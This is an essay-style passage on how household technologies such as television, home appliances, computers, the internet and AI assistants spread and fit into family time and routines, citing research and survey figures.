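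Television was also simple to use. Anyone who could use a radio could use a television, and many of the programmes were the same as on radio. The internet took more skill, and skilled users got far more out of it than beginners, which would explain why education mattered so much.

The remaining reason is social. A product has a *network externality* if its value to one user rises as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless until someone else has one. The effect is weaker for television, because people can watch it even if none of their friends own a set, but someone without one is left out when colleagues talk about last night's programme. DiMaggio and Cohen think this pressure to take part helped television reach nearly everyone. They found that people who belonged to more clubs and lodges in 1957 were more likely to watch, which supports their view, although sociable people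 may differ from others in ways that the survey missed.

The internet's externalities are stronger but more selective. The value of e-mail depends on whether one's own friends and relatives use it. Papadakis cites a study in which people who used e-mail more than the Web were more likely to still be online a year later. DiMaggio and Cohen argue that this dependence on personal contacts could slow the internet's spread among groups with few social ties to early adopters. They had expected race to matter less online than for television, because online material was more varied, but they were wrong. They attribute the persistent gap to separate social networks. Black and Hispanic people in white-collar jobs, who presumably had more contact with people already online, were closer to similar white people in their internet use. The explanation is plausible, but DiMaggio and Cohen did not observe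 anyone's contacts, and office jobs also gave people computers to practise on.

### Did the internet level off lower?

Another twenty-five years of data have accumulated since DiMaggio and Cohen predicted that the internet would level off at a lower share of homes than television, mainly because of its monthly fee. They also concluded that the digital divide would probably persist indefinitely without concerted public action.

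Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) puts internet use at 97 percent of adults. The forecast was wrong on that measure. The slowdown in 2001 was temporary, and internet use kept rising for two decades, from 55 percent in 2001 to 76 percent in 2010 and 90 percent in 2019. It spread much more slowly than television, passing 80 percent only in 2012.

The forecast looks better for home subscriptions, which are what the argument about monthly fees was really about. The share of adults with broadband at home is 78 percent. It has stayed between 77 and 80 percent in every survey since 2021, below the 87 percent of homes that had a television in 1960. McClain and Bishop (2026), in *What we know about internet use, smartphone ownership and digital divides*, break down the 2025 survey by income:

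| Share of US adults, 2025 | Household income under $30,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband at home | 54% | 94% |
| Smartphone but no home broadband | 34% | 4% |
| One or the other | 88% | 98% |
| Online almost constantly | 34% | 50% |

A 40-point gap in home broadband shrinks to 10 points when smartphones are counted too. DiMaggio and Cohen knew that phones could reach the internet, slowly, but did not foresee that they would narrow the gap. This also complicates their reasoning about fees, because phone plans normally charge monthly fees too. Many poorer households evidently will pay every month for one connection but not two, and they choose the one they can carry around.

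The gap in internet use between education levels has narrowed too. In 2000, 78 percent of college graduates and 19 percent of adults without a high-school diploma used the internet. In 2026 the figures are 99 percent for graduates and 93 percent for adults with a high-school education or less. Pew Research Center replaced telephone polls with web and mail surveys in 2023, which may account for part of the recent narrowing. Use among people aged 65 and over rose from 75 to 88 percent between the last telephone poll and the first of the new surveys, which seems too fast to come from new users alone.

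An S-curve also can't predict a decline. The share of adults under 30 with broadband reached 81 percent in 2013 and is 74 percent today, while the share of all adults who rely on a smartphone alone has doubled since 2013. A curve fitted to young people's subscriptions in 2013 would not have predicted the drop, because another device caused it.

### Smart homes and household AI

Most connected devices need a home connection, so the share of homes with broadband limits how many can easily use them. Like a television, a $99.99 Echo Dot is a one-time purchase with free basic service. But a family without broadband would have to pay for that too, or use a phone's connection. If smart-home devices continue to depend on home broadband, they will probably peak at a smaller share of homes than television did, with a larger ownership gap between high- and low-income households than phones have.

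There are fewer obstacles to adopting an assistant on a phone, since McClain and Bishop report that 91 percent of adults have a smartphone. It is also easier to start using than the early internet was, because people can talk to it, so the education gap might be smaller than it was online in 2001. But people who know what to ask may get much more out of it, as skilled users did from the internet, and paid versions again require a monthly fee. Social pressure to have an assistant seems weaker than it was for television or e-mail, because an assistant can set a timer or answer a question even if no one else in the street has one. That could change if schools or relatives begin to expect people to have one.

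All these comparisons depend on whether "having" a device means owning it, being able to use it or using it daily. Most families who bought a television watched it for hours a day, so owning one and using it daily were nearly the same. That was less true of home computers. Papadakis cites a long-term study of early buyers in which nearly a fifth of families had stopped using the machine within two years. In 2025, 96 percent of American adults used the internet, 90 percent used it daily, and 41 percent said they were online almost constantly. That last figure was 63 percent among adults under 30 and 14 percent among those 65 and over.

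Household AI makes this problem worse because it can arrive as a software update. If 40 of every 100 homes have a smart speaker and the manufacturer gives them all a new assistant overnight, the share of homes able to use it jumps from zero to 40 percent. A year later, perhaps 10 of those 40 homes use it every day. A company could accurately report 40 percent adoption, and a sceptic 10 percent. Amazon's figure of "hundreds of millions" of Alexa users is ambiguous in the same way.

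The Bass model doesn't describe the jump, because nobody decided to buy anything. It might still describe how daily use spreads among the 40 homes, as people hear what their friends do with the assistant. People who receive an update also differ from those who would have bought a new device. They may have chosen the speaker years earlier to play music, and some may not want a conversational assistant. If a manufacturer updates some owners' speakers before others, researchers could compare the two groups, though they would have weeks or months rather than the years the television freeze provided.

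Television also got cheaper as it spread. The average price of a set fell from about $400 in 1948 to $308 in 1951. Colour sets had started at $1,000, but by 1967 Philco-Ford was selling one for $299 and increasing its sales by 65 percent in a generally poor half-year, according to TIME.

The devices people use for household AI may not get cheaper in the same way. A rise in phone prices would probably hurt poorer Americans most, because a third of adults in the lowest income group have a smartphone but no home broadband. Many of them would keep their old phones longer and get only the AI that manufacturers still provided for those phones.

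## Devices that use time and devices that save it

Using a device takes time, and a day has only 24 hours. A family that starts watching television for two hours every evening has to take those hours from something else, unless it does two things at once. *Displacement* is the reduction in time or attention given to other activities when a new one is added to the day.

Television is a *time-using device*, which people buy to fill time enjoyably, while a washing machine is a *time-saving device*, meant to shorten a task. Television did take time from other activities, including some that researchers might not have thought to check. Time-saving appliances saved far less time than their buyers probably hoped, at least in the first half of the twentieth century.

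### What gives way when the day is full

Media researchers have long suspected that a new medium takes time mainly from activities that serve the same need. If so, television should have taken time from cinema and radio, which also offered an evening's entertainment, but not from cooking or church-going. A forecaster can use this idea to decide where to look first. But people may also take the time from whatever they value least, even if it isn't entertainment.

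In *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, Bowden and Offer (1994) suggest that television viewing grew until another hour of it gave no more satisfaction than an hour of housework. Someone with a new set might first skip the least useful half-hour of dusting. As she watches more, the next programme is a bit less interesting and the neglected housework a bit more urgent, until she no longer gives up housework to watch more. Bowden and Offer conclude that appliances did not shorten domestic working hours until television took up a large share of that time. If they are right, people cut back on housework partly because they had something better to do.

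Testing either idea requires records of whole days, such as time diaries, in which people write down what they are doing every five to fifteen minutes. Asking people afterwards how long they usually spend on things gives unreliable answers. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, cites surveys in which people's answers added up to between 187 and 250 hours for a 168-hour week.

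American time-diary studies have been nationally representative only since 1965, too late to record television's arrival. By then nearly every home had a set, and the few families without one were probably unusual in other ways too.

Scott and Pavlisa (2025), in *Labor-Saving Durables, Women’s Labor-Force Participation, and Government Macroeconomic Policy*, point out that people could watch television while they washed clothes, cleaned or looked after children. An hour of viewing then takes less than an hour from other activities. Gentzkow's viewing figures are also household totals, so if the children watched in the afternoon and their parents in the evening, no one person watched for all of those hours.

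### Television and work

Paid work and television serve very different needs, so if television reduced employment, that would show that it displaces much more than similar activities. Researchers can use the licence freeze to test this without diaries. In *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, Fenton and Koenig (2025) combined Social Security work histories with station opening dates. They estimate that a station launch reduced the probability of working by about 0.3 percentage points.

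Older people account for most of the fall in employment. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025), employment among people over 50 fell by about 0.3 percentage points after a television launch, and the effect grew over the following years. The estimate for people under 50 was roughly a third of that size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Retirement rates rose by 0.25 percentage points, which works out at retiring about two months earlier on average. The average would be the same if one worker in twelve retired two years early and the others did not change their plans.

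The age pattern makes sense, because a 35-year-old with a family to support can hardly quit a job to watch television, while a 63-year-old with some savings may already be considering retirement, and a more enjoyable day at home could settle the decision. Fenton and Koenig think this supports the idea that television helped turn retirement from a necessity into "golden years" of enjoyment. More generous pensions probably mattered too, but they reached places that got television early and places that got it late alike.

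The effect is real but small, and Fenton and Koenig note that earlier economic models had implied a larger one, which is a reason for caution when reading about computer games. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) studies men aged 21 to 30, whose working hours have fallen more since 2004 than those of older men or of women. These young men also shifted their free time towards video games and recreational computing. Because men who lose work for other reasons also have more time to play, Aguiar and colleagues use time diaries to estimate how much gaming normally grows when people have more free time. They attribute growth beyond that to better games, which make time off more valuable and work less attractive by comparison. Regulators' decisions brought television to some cities years before others, but good video games had no such staggered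 arrival, so this result depends much more on a model than the television result does.

Television can also increase employment. Britain switched from analogue to digital television on different dates in different places, and *Television and the Labor Supply* (Nieto Castro, 2025) compares more than 40,000 small areas before and after the switch. Employment rose, mainly because more mothers took part-time jobs. Children watched more television, which kept them busy and saved their mothers time. Mothers did fewer hours of housework and reported lighter family burdens.

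This makes it hard to predict an effect on work from the device alone. Better home entertainment seems to have led some older Americans to leave their jobs, and to have helped some British mothers take jobs. An AI assistant that keeps a four-year-old talking for half an hour could save a parent's time in much the same way, whatever its effect on the child. If assistants make days at home more enjoyable for adults, people close to retirement are probably the first group to check for people leaving work.

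### Home computers and streaming

Early home computers changed people's days too, although the evidence is much weaker. *Computing in the home* (Vitalari et al., 1985) studied 282 users and found major changes in how they divided their time. The changes depended on whether someone had used computers before buying one. Other American surveys from the 1980s found that families who got a computer watched less television, as one would expect if the two compete for the same evening hours.

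But the early buyers chose to get a computer, and better-educated families were more likely to do so. Someone who has just become fascinated by programming may buy a computer and lose interest in television at the same time. The surveys also found that practical uses were growing faster than entertainment, so many families evidently did not treat the computer as a second television.

Streaming allows a more careful test, because companies record what people watch. In *A Design-Based Matching Framework for Staggered Adoption with Time-Varying Confounding*, Kim and Lee (2025) used data from March to November 2021 on 9,627 Korean households that got their television through a broadband provider. Between June and September, 1,737 of them subscribed to Netflix. Kim and Lee matched these households with others that had similar viewing habits until then but had not subscribed.

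After subscribing to Netflix, households watched an estimated 0.7 to 4.8 fewer hours per month of the provider's own on-demand video, depending on when they subscribed and how long afterwards Kim and Lee measured their viewing. Live viewing did not change significantly, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change of several hours a month. This fits the older idea about similar needs quite well. People could choose a film from either service, but Netflix was a poor substitute for live news or sport.

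The provider's figures leave out the hours people spent on Netflix. Total viewing may therefore have risen a lot, taking time from activities that television companies don't record. Matching also cannot account for reasons for subscribing that don't show up in past viewing, such as a friend's recommendation or an injury that keeps someone at home.

### Did appliances save time?

*The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (Cowan, 1976) examines what happened to middle-class American women when their household equipment changed. That equipment changed quickly. About a quarter of American dwellings had electricity in 1917, and about four-fifths had it by 1930. In a 1929 survey of 100 Ford employees, 98 had an electric iron at home and 49 had a washing machine.

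These washing machines did not reduce laundry time much. Their cycles were not automatic, so a woman had to stand by, start and stop the machine, add soap and put the clothes through a wringer by hand. Cowan thinks the machines removed much of the drudgery, but even that is uncertain, because studies of physical effort found that the hardest part was lifting and hauling wet washing, which the machines did not make easier.

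Other improvements removed some chores and added new ones. With running hot water, nobody had to carry and heat it, but a bathroom was another room to keep spotless. Standards rose as well. Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* describes how some families used to haul their rugs outside twice a year and beat them. If each beating took six hours, that was 12 hours a year. A family with a vacuum cleaner that did the job in half an hour would spend 26 hours a year on it if they vacuumed every week. In *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, Daminger says that wearing a shirt for days on end stopped being acceptable as washing became easier.

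Appliances also moved work from paid help to the housewife. In a later book, which Ramey quotes, Cowan argued that an American housewife of 1950 could produce alone what her counterpart of 1850 needed three or four servants to produce. In Britain, laundry work also moved into the home. According to Scott and Pavlisa, the share of British households using laundry services fell from 43 percent in the late 1940s to 28 percent in 1968. A family that buys a washing machine and stops sending out its sheets has more laundry to do at home.

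Cowan's evidence in 1976 came largely from women's magazines, whose articles and advertisements describe how people were supposed to keep house, a standard many readers presumably didn't meet. Economists were also sceptical, since some believed that housework had declined enormously. Many of them used figures from the economic historian Lebergott, who estimated that housewives' housework fell by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966.

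Ramey traced that figure to its sources and found a mistake. One source was a dissertation on 60 Pennsylvania families between 1912 and 1914, in which housewives estimated that they spent 56 hours a week on housework. Servants and other family members did another 46. Lebergott had used the household total of 102 hours as though the housewife had done all the work herself. Another of his sources was a social activist who had not conducted a study.

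Ramey's own estimates draw on diaries from thousands of women, adjusted for differences between the women who kept them and the country as a whole. They cover unpaid cooking, cleaning, shopping and care of family members:

| Change in weekly hours, prime-age adults | 1900–1965 | 1965–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | −6 | −12 |
| Men | +7 | +6 |

Across the whole population, including children and older people, time spent on this work rose by about two hours a week per person over the century. The early figures for housewives are fairly reliable, but those for men and employed women come from fewer studies.

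These figures largely support Cowan on hours. Electricity, running water and appliances spread mostly before 1950, yet women's housework had fallen by only six hours by 1965. For full-time housewives, changes in education and in the number and age of children could account for the entire fall. Women's housework then fell by nine hours in the next decade, when most of the machines had been around for years. The timing also fits poorly with Bowden and Offer's account, because if television had taken much time from housework, hours would probably have fallen further by 1965.

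Ramey disagrees that this is a paradox, because economic theory does not imply that appliances must save time. In her model, a household devotes a fixed share of its resources, including its time valued at the wage it could earn, to running the home, and divides that share between machines and its own work. The effect of cheaper machines depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, ε, which is the percentage by which a household raises its ratio of machines to hours when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to wages.

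Take an invented household that devotes the equivalent of 60 hours a week to the home. It spends 20 hours' worth of wages on machines and does 40 hours of work. If the price of machines then halves, the hours of work become

60 ÷ (1 + ½ × 2^(ε−1)).

| How easily machines replace work | Hours of work afterwards |
|---|---|
| Easily (ε = 2) | 30 |
| Moderately (ε = 1) | 40 |
| With difficulty (ε = 0.5) | 44 |

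When machines can't easily replace people's work, cheaper machines increase housework. The household buys more equipment that someone still has to attend to, so the family has cleaner clothes but spends slightly more time on housework. An automatic machine, which people can leave running, is closer to the case in the top row.

Economic historians have other replies to Cowan. Mokyr, whom Ramey cites, argues that people had good reason to raise their standards, because they had learned that clean houses and nutritious meals could protect their families' health. On this account, appliances did benefit families, through better health instead of more free time. Scott and Pavlisa cite research showing that time spent on cooking, laundry and cleaning fell much more than time spent on housework as a whole, which also includes childcare and shopping.

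They also cite an American study from 1974 in which employed married women did 26 hours of housework a week, compared with 55 for other married women. Family size and income explain part of that gap. Still, many women were evidently running a home in about half the usual time, which would have been very difficult with a coal stove and a washtub. Appliances seem to have made shorter hours of housework possible long before most households chose them, and better job opportunities may have persuaded more women to cut their hours. Scott and Pavlisa report one British estimate that cheaper appliances explain 10 to 15 percent of the rise in women's employment between 1975 and 1999, a substantial share that still leaves most of the rise to other causes.

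Trends in housework also differed by class. In Britain, middle-class women's housework rose substantially between the mid-1930s and the mid-1960s as servants became scarce, while working-class women's hours fell from 1950 onwards. A national average can hide both changes, and Cowan wrote about the middle class.

### Why entertainment spread faster

Bowden and Offer found that electrical goods for entertainment spread faster than those for housework in both the United States and Britain. Scott and Pavlisa explain why this might be typical. An hour of entertainment gives people more pleasure than an hour less of work, and the whole family can enjoy a television. A washing machine in the 1950s mainly benefited the housewife. Her husband usually earned most of the money, and he may have cared more about his evening entertainment than about saving her work on laundry. Entertainment devices also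 improved quickly and became cheaper.

Some evidence suggests that who earned the money affected whether a household owned a washing machine. In a 1953 British survey, an extra £10 of a wife's annual earnings was associated with a 0.19-point higher chance of owning one, compared with 0.08 points for an extra £10 of her husband's. But a more direct test, using the wife's earnings as a share of her husband's, found no clear effect. Wives with jobs also had less time for laundry, which gave them a reason to want a machine regardless of who controlled the budget.

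British policy complicates the comparison. In 1959, 93 percent of American homes had a washing machine and 98 percent had a refrigerator, compared with 29 and 15 percent in England and Wales. But vacuum cleaners, which were much cheaper, were about equally common in both places, so the British do not seem to have disliked labour-saving machines. A washing machine cost between £120 and £174, or nine to thirteen weeks' wages for a male manual worker. For most of the 1950s the government charged purchase tax of at least 50 percent of the wholesale price, and credit rules often required buyers to pay half the price up front. Scott and Pavlisa blame these measures for much of Britain's delay in adopting the appliances.

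They are probably right about the gap between Britain and America. It is less clear that taxes explain why entertainment devices spread faster within Britain, because changes in tax and credit rules also disrupted television sales. The American figures also show that a device that spreads more slowly does not necessarily end up in fewer homes. By 1959 more American homes had a refrigerator than a television, although refrigerators had been on sale for much longer.

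### Generative AI on the home computer

The most detailed evidence so far on AI and household time comes from *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), which uses browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. A language model sorted about 160,000 websites, apart from advertising sites, into productive, leisure and mixed use. Facebook counts as leisure, YouTube as mixed and Google as productive. UCLA Anderson Review points out that Google counts as productive even when someone is searching for entertainment.

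Self-selection is a problem here too, since a person who has just lost a job might use ChatGPT to write applications and also spend more time online. Blank and colleagues therefore calculated how much of each household's browsing time in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, went to sites whose main activities ChatGPT could later help with, such as Wikipedia or the study site Quizlet. They call this the household's exposure. Households with high exposure had more reason to adopt ChatGPT, whatever happened to them later.

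Their main comparison covers 42,886 households in 2022 and 2024. They estimate that using ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5 and left productive browsing unchanged, even counting time spent on ChatGPT. Leisure's share of browsing rose by 31 percentage points.

A 4.5-fold increase sounds implausible, but it comes from a small average difference between groups of households. If two groups of a thousand households are similar except that one had exposure one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between households, that group contains about 25 more ChatGPT users, and its leisure browsing grew by about 4 percent more on average. The method assumes that the 25 additional users account for the whole difference, so the estimated effect for each of them is very large.

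Any other reason for exposed households to browse more for fun gets magnified in the same way. For instance, many highly exposed sites are for schoolwork, and a household that used them heavily in 2021 may have had a teenager who finished school by 2024 and started playing more games. Blank and colleagues adjust for the general types of site people visited and find no difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT's release, which weakens the objection but does not remove it.

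The estimates are also imprecise. The paper's statistics imply a 95 percent range of about 1.1 to 18 times the previous level for leisure browsing, and of less than half to nearly three times the previous level for productive browsing. The shift towards leisure is therefore much better established than its size or the claim that productive time stayed the same.

Even taken at face value, the results do not directly show that ChatGPT freed any time. Productive browsing stayed level while total time on the computer more than tripled. If people had finished their chores faster and used the spare minutes for fun, productive browsing should have fallen. The extra hours must have come from something the records do not cover, perhaps television, sleep or the phone.

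Blank and colleagues infer the time saving from a model. They use rainy weather, which keeps people indoors, to estimate how households normally divide extra time at the computer. By that estimate, a 4.5-fold rise in leisure browsing would come with a 2.8-fold rise in productive browsing. Since productive browsing hardly rose, they conclude that people were getting 76 to 176 percent more done per hour. Studies of workplaces have mostly found gains of 25 to 56 percent. Gains could be larger at home, because people doing their own taxes or travel planning are usually beginners. But the calculation assumes that households wanted to do much more of these tasks, which may not be true.

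The records support part of the explanation. In the half-hours when people used ChatGPT, about 80 percent of their browsing was on productive sites and less than 8 percent on leisure sites. Adopters also spent a smaller share of their time on search engines and news, which ChatGPT can partly replace, and a larger share on games, which it mostly can't. So people do not seem to have used ChatGPT mainly for entertainment, at least on these computers.

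The share of time spent on education sites did not clearly increase. Blank told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that people do not seem to be using the time to learn new skills. SIEPR says they instead used Instagram, watched Netflix and relaxed with friends, although browsing records cannot show the last of these.

By the end of 2024 only 16 percent of the households had ever used ChatGPT on a home computer, and the data do not include phones. Assistants have since become able to carry out multi-step tasks, which should save more time than answering questions does, so the 2024 figures may no longer apply.

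### Classifying smart devices, assistants and robots

Many connected devices don't fit well in either group. Turning a thermostat by hand takes a few seconds, so a connected one saves almost no time, although it may save energy. A doorbell camera can spare someone a walk to the door, but it may also send ten unneeded alerts a day. A smart speaker that plays music uses time, but like radio, it displaces other activities much less than television does.

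A conversational assistant can use time or save it, depending on the request. Someone might ask it to compare three insurance policies and then chat with it for an hour about a football match. The comparison probably displaces searching and reading, and the chat probably displaces television, social media or a conversation with a friend. Counting the total hours spent with the assistant would combine the two uses, even though an hour spent on the comparison might save three hours and the chat would save none. Researchers would need to know what people used the assistant for and what they would have done without it.

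Cowan's point about servants and laundries applies here too. If an assistant lets people contest a parking fine or prepare a complicated tax return, some will do so themselves instead of paying a professional or letting the matter drop. Each task takes less time than it would unaided, but the household may end up doing more of them. People will probably find this worthwhile, just as families liked having clean shirts, but the time saved per task is a poor guide to how much free time they will have.

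Housework robots are the clearest case of a time-saving device, although forecasters have been predicting them for decades. How much time a robot saves depends on the steps it leaves for people. Suppose a family spends three hours a week on laundry, half of it on folding. A robot that does all the folding but needs 15 minutes of loading and checking cuts the total to an hour and three-quarters. If the family then changes its sheets and towels more often and doubles its washing, the total rises to three and a half hours, more than it spent without the robot. A robot that handled the whole job, from basket to cupboard, would save time even if the family washed far more.

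Televisions spread into homes faster than washing machines, which suggests that people will take up AI for entertainment faster than robots for chores. One reason for that difference may be weaker now, because men do about 13 more hours of housework a week than in 1900 and so have more to gain from a robot. But robots still compete for money and space with devices the whole family can enjoy, and many families can try an AI assistant on a phone they already own.

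## How households fit a device into rooms, rules and relationships

A family that has bought a television still has to decide where to put it, who chooses the programme and whether it stays on during dinner. Two families with the same set may decide differently, so it may change their evenings differently. *Domestication* is the process by which a household gives a new device a place, rules of use and a meaning. The term is a metaphor from taming wild animals.

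The idea comes largely from Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley (2003), in *Information and communication technologies and the moral economy of the household*, a chapter that first appeared in 1992. They divide the process into four overlapping stages, which Haddon (2007), in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*, explains more plainly:

- *Appropriation* is how the device gets into the home, including any argument about whether to have it.
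- *Objectification* is where people put it, and what that position means to them.
- *Incorporation* is how they fit it into the routines of the day.
- *Conversion* is how they show it to other people or talk about it, and so tell them something about themselves.

Families go through these stages with their own values in mind, which Silverstone and colleagues call the household's "moral economy". The rules they make for the telephone therefore depend on the family as well as the device. A teenager may use it to build a circle of friends and a mother to keep up with relatives, while both parents worry about the bill and unwelcome callers.

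The opposite view is that a device has much the same effect on every home it enters. Studies that compare counties that got television early with those that got it late cannot easily settle the matter, because they estimate averages. Suppose 100 families each lose an hour of conversation a day to television. The average loss would be the same if 50 families lost two hours and the other 50, who keep the set off at meals, lost none. Household rules hardly matter in the first case, but in the second a forecast based only on the average would be wrong for every family.

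Domestication theory would be weakened if families with very different rules and values ended up using a device in the same way, or if families that began with strict rules relaxed them until every home treated the device alike. Researchers also have to say in advance which families will differ, because no evidence could contradict the theory if every outcome counts as the family having "negotiated" with the device.

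Silverstone and colleagues claim that fitting a home computer into the household often changes the computer much more than it changes the family's routines. The same claim would be hard to believe of television, since most families who bought a set soon watched it for hours a day. The evidence behind the theory is also hard to check. The original project studied 20 families in depth, but Haddon reports that most of these cases were never widely read and that many later commentators seem to know only one.

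### Finding a place for the television

For *Make Room for TV*, Spigel (1992) read every issue of four American home magazines from 1948 to 1955. The magazines addressed white middle-class women, and most readers were less well off than the families in the photographs. The advice shows what editors thought readers worried about, but it is weaker evidence of what people did at home. The magazines were also presenting television as normal furniture before most Americans could receive a signal.

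Children often influenced a family's decision to buy a television. Surveys found that families with children were more likely to buy one than childless couples, and sellers noticed. In 1950 a group of dealers and manufacturers ran newspaper advertisements warning parents that their daughter would never admit how humiliating it was to beg a neighbour to let her watch television. Parents, teachers and clergy complained, and the group dropped the campaign.

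Households then had to find a place for the set. *Better Homes and Gardens* suggested in 1949 that it could go in the living room, the game room or somewhere visible from the living room, dining room and kitchen. In 1951 the magazines were showing sets in bedrooms, basements and converted garages. Making room for the set often meant moving something else. In *American Home*, the grand piano that had dominated model living rooms in 1948 was gradually replaced by an upright in the basement. One woman wrote to a television magazine hoping to swap "a perfectly good piano" for a picture or two.

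Some magazines in the early 1950s showed readers how to hide the television, although historians often describe the early set as a status symbol. In 1951 *American Home* proposed hinged panels covered with false book spines, and in 1953 *House Beautiful* showed a cocktail table from which the set rose at the push of a button. Spigel suggests that as poorer families bought televisions, people with upper-class tastes came to see the sets as vulgar. If so, a set that impressed some visitors could embarrass its owner in front of others.

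Parents also set rules for watching. Van Brokhane, who produced educational radio for New York schools, put the set in a downstairs playroom and let his teenage daughter watch before dinner but not after it on school nights. Another family let a boy watch his favourite morning programme once he had dressed and tidied his room. In a *Better Homes and Gardens* survey, 40 percent of the parents who answered disapproved of some programmes their children wanted to see.

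Fitting television into a housewife's day was harder because she could not easily watch a screen while she worked, so broadcasters adapted their programmes. DuMont, an early network, planned daytime shows for its New York station that people could enjoy just by listening. In Detroit, the hosts of a three-hour programme told women to carry on with what they were doing and promised to blow a whistle or ring a bell when something interesting came up. This is good evidence for domestication, since household routines changed the programmes.

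Many owners said that television had brought their families together. In a 1951 study in Atlanta, one woman said that her restless husband now relaxed at home, and another said that she and her husband argued less. But Maccoby, who studied families in Cambridge, Massachusetts, found that they interacted very little while watching and spent less time together otherwise. Both accounts could be right if families sat in the same room more often but talked less. The owners' accounts may be unreliable, though. Spigel notes that the surveys often contradict one another, and that people's answers were remarkably similar to what they could read in magazines and advertisements.

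### From one set to several

Early advertisements for televisions usually showed the whole family in a semicircle around the set. By 1952 more of them showed people watching alone or in smaller groups. In 1955 General Electric promoted a second, portable set with a picture of a mother and daughter watching a cooking programme in the kitchen while the father watched football in the living room. Magazines increasingly treated separation as a way to avoid family arguments. DuMont built a set called the Duoscope, which never caught on. It showed two broadcasts on top of each other, so that a husband and wife wearing different polarised glasses could sit together and watch different programmes.

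In a 1954 national survey, 85 percent of respondents kept their set in the living room. Second sets spread quickly in the 1960s.

Many conclusions about the shared television set no longer applied once children had their own. When a family of four had one television in the living room, they had to agree on a programme or somebody missed out. Children saw comedies meant for adults because the adults had them on, and parents knew roughly what their children were watching because they could hear it. Once each child has a set in the bedroom, the family has little reason to fight over programmes, but the parents no longer overhear what their children are watching.

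In 1953, a researcher could have correctly concluded that television drew families into one room, but that finding depended on families having only one screen. Conclusions about lost sleep have held up better, because a film that ends at midnight keeps people up whichever room they watch it in. Some findings about household AI may also depend on people sharing a device. What researchers learn from a kitchen speaker, where everyone hears the questions and answers, may not apply to the same assistant on a teenager's phone.

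### Home computers without a clear use

British families bought computers in large numbers in the 1980s. For *Technology, Consumption and the Future*, Skinner (1992) interviewed owners in 1987 and 1988 and found that many had started with only a vague idea of what the machine could do or how it would fit into their lives. They bought it partly because they believed computers would be important. "Finding a use" came later, and people's interest often rose and fell over the years.

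Early home computers left a lot for buyers to work out. Sinclair began selling the ZX80 in January 1980 for £99.95 and advertised it as able to do anything from playing chess to running a power station. It was not designed to run ready-made software, so owners could mainly use it to learn how it worked. Even later in the boom, a typical home computer used a television as its monitor, so in a home with one set, a person learning to program could keep everyone else from watching television.

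Manufacturers could not control how people used their computers either. Acorn worked hard to promote its BBC Micro as a practical family machine, but it became a favourite of hobbyists. Sinclair and Commodore had mixed feelings about how popular their computers were for games. All this fits domestication theory well, although it is not a fully independent test because Silverstone supervised Skinner's thesis. A cheap machine with no obvious purpose is also an easy case for the theory, because it leaves a family with much more to decide than a washing machine does.

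American surveys and field studies by a separate team, which began in the early 1980s, found some of the same uncertainty. Many families were unsure whether the computer belonged in the living room, a bedroom or the family room (Venkatesh, 1996, *Computers and Other Interactive Technologies for the Home*). Nearly 70 percent of computer use was for work. Men accounted for 75 percent of all use, and women and boys for about 12 percent each, which leaves almost none for girls.

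Video recorders and home computers came on the market at about the same time, but by 1990 recorders were in at least 70 percent of homes and computers in about 20 percent. Venkatesh thinks the recorder had an easier start because it was added to the television, which already had a place and a purpose. Few homes had anything comparable to add a computer to.

### Teenagers and the HomeNet trial

By the mid-1990s the main user was often someone else. Kraut, Scherlis and colleagues (1996) gave 48 Pittsburgh families internet access for *HomeNet* and recorded how they used it. The 157 participants came from four neighbourhoods, and a quarter had family incomes below $35,000. Each family could borrow a computer or buy it at half price, and received a modem, an extra telephone line and about three hours of training. Anyone over eight could have an account. The first report is mainly about who used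 the connection and what for, though the trial later became better known for its findings on loneliness.

Computers logged the families' activity, so the results do not depend on anyone's memory. During the first weeks, about three-quarters of participants went online at least once a week. By week 22 only about half did, partly because the school holidays had started. Thirty-one people never logged in from home, while the heaviest users logged in nearly 500 times, about three times a day.

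In 41 of the 48 families, the heaviest user was a child. About 42 percent of participants were under 18, so if age made no difference, a child would have come first in roughly 20 families. Before the trial, participants thought of computers as useful for schoolwork, learning and household chores, but once online they mostly chatted. The median teenager sent almost six times as many e-mails as the median adult, and 94 percent of teenagers' messages went to other teenagers. Several parents set limits after their children's use of live chat began to look almost like an addiction.

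The way Kraut and colleagues chose the families probably exaggerates the teenagers' lead. They recruited students who worked on school newspapers, along with the students' families and some of their teachers. These teenagers presumably liked writing and felt that the project was partly theirs. Kraut and colleagues also report that where the heaviest user was online more, the rest of the family tended to be too (a correlation of 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match). Teenagers may have drawn their parents in, but the same pattern would appear if some families simply liked computers more or had fewer technical problems.

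HomeNet supports part of the domestication view. People with the same equipment and training differed widely in how much they used it. Teenagers, white participants and males were online more, but neither income nor education predicted who would use it most. Age, race, sex and the other characteristics that Kraut and colleagues measured explained 45 percent of the variation in use. The rest could reflect family rules, friends or chance.

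The contrast with the 1980s is harder to interpret because the machine changed along with its use. Men had used home computers mainly for work, and teenagers later used them to talk to friends. Families may have given the computer a new meaning, but most home computers of the early 1980s had no network connection, so teenagers couldn't have used them to chat with classmates whatever the family's rules. The most reasonable reading is that the technology determines which uses are possible, and households choose among them within limits set by money, skill and what their friends are doing.

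### One person installs it, everyone lives with it

With connected devices, one member of the household often makes many of those choices for the others. For *You, Me, and IoT*, Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2020) interviewed 13 Americans who each shared a home and at least one such device with other people, then surveyed 508 more online. Their broad definition of a connected device included games consoles, which three-quarters of the survey respondents had, as well as smart televisions (64 percent), home assistants or hubs (43 percent) and security cameras (13 percent).

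| Survey respondents who reported that | Share |
|---|---|
| Devices had improved relationships at home | 49% |
| Devices had caused disagreements | 23% |
| They had disagreed about privacy risks | 22% |
| Devices had caused tension by not working as expected | 20% |
| They had disagreed about whether to have the devices | 14% |
| They had disagreed about who should control them | 12% |
| They had used a device to monitor someone | 15% |
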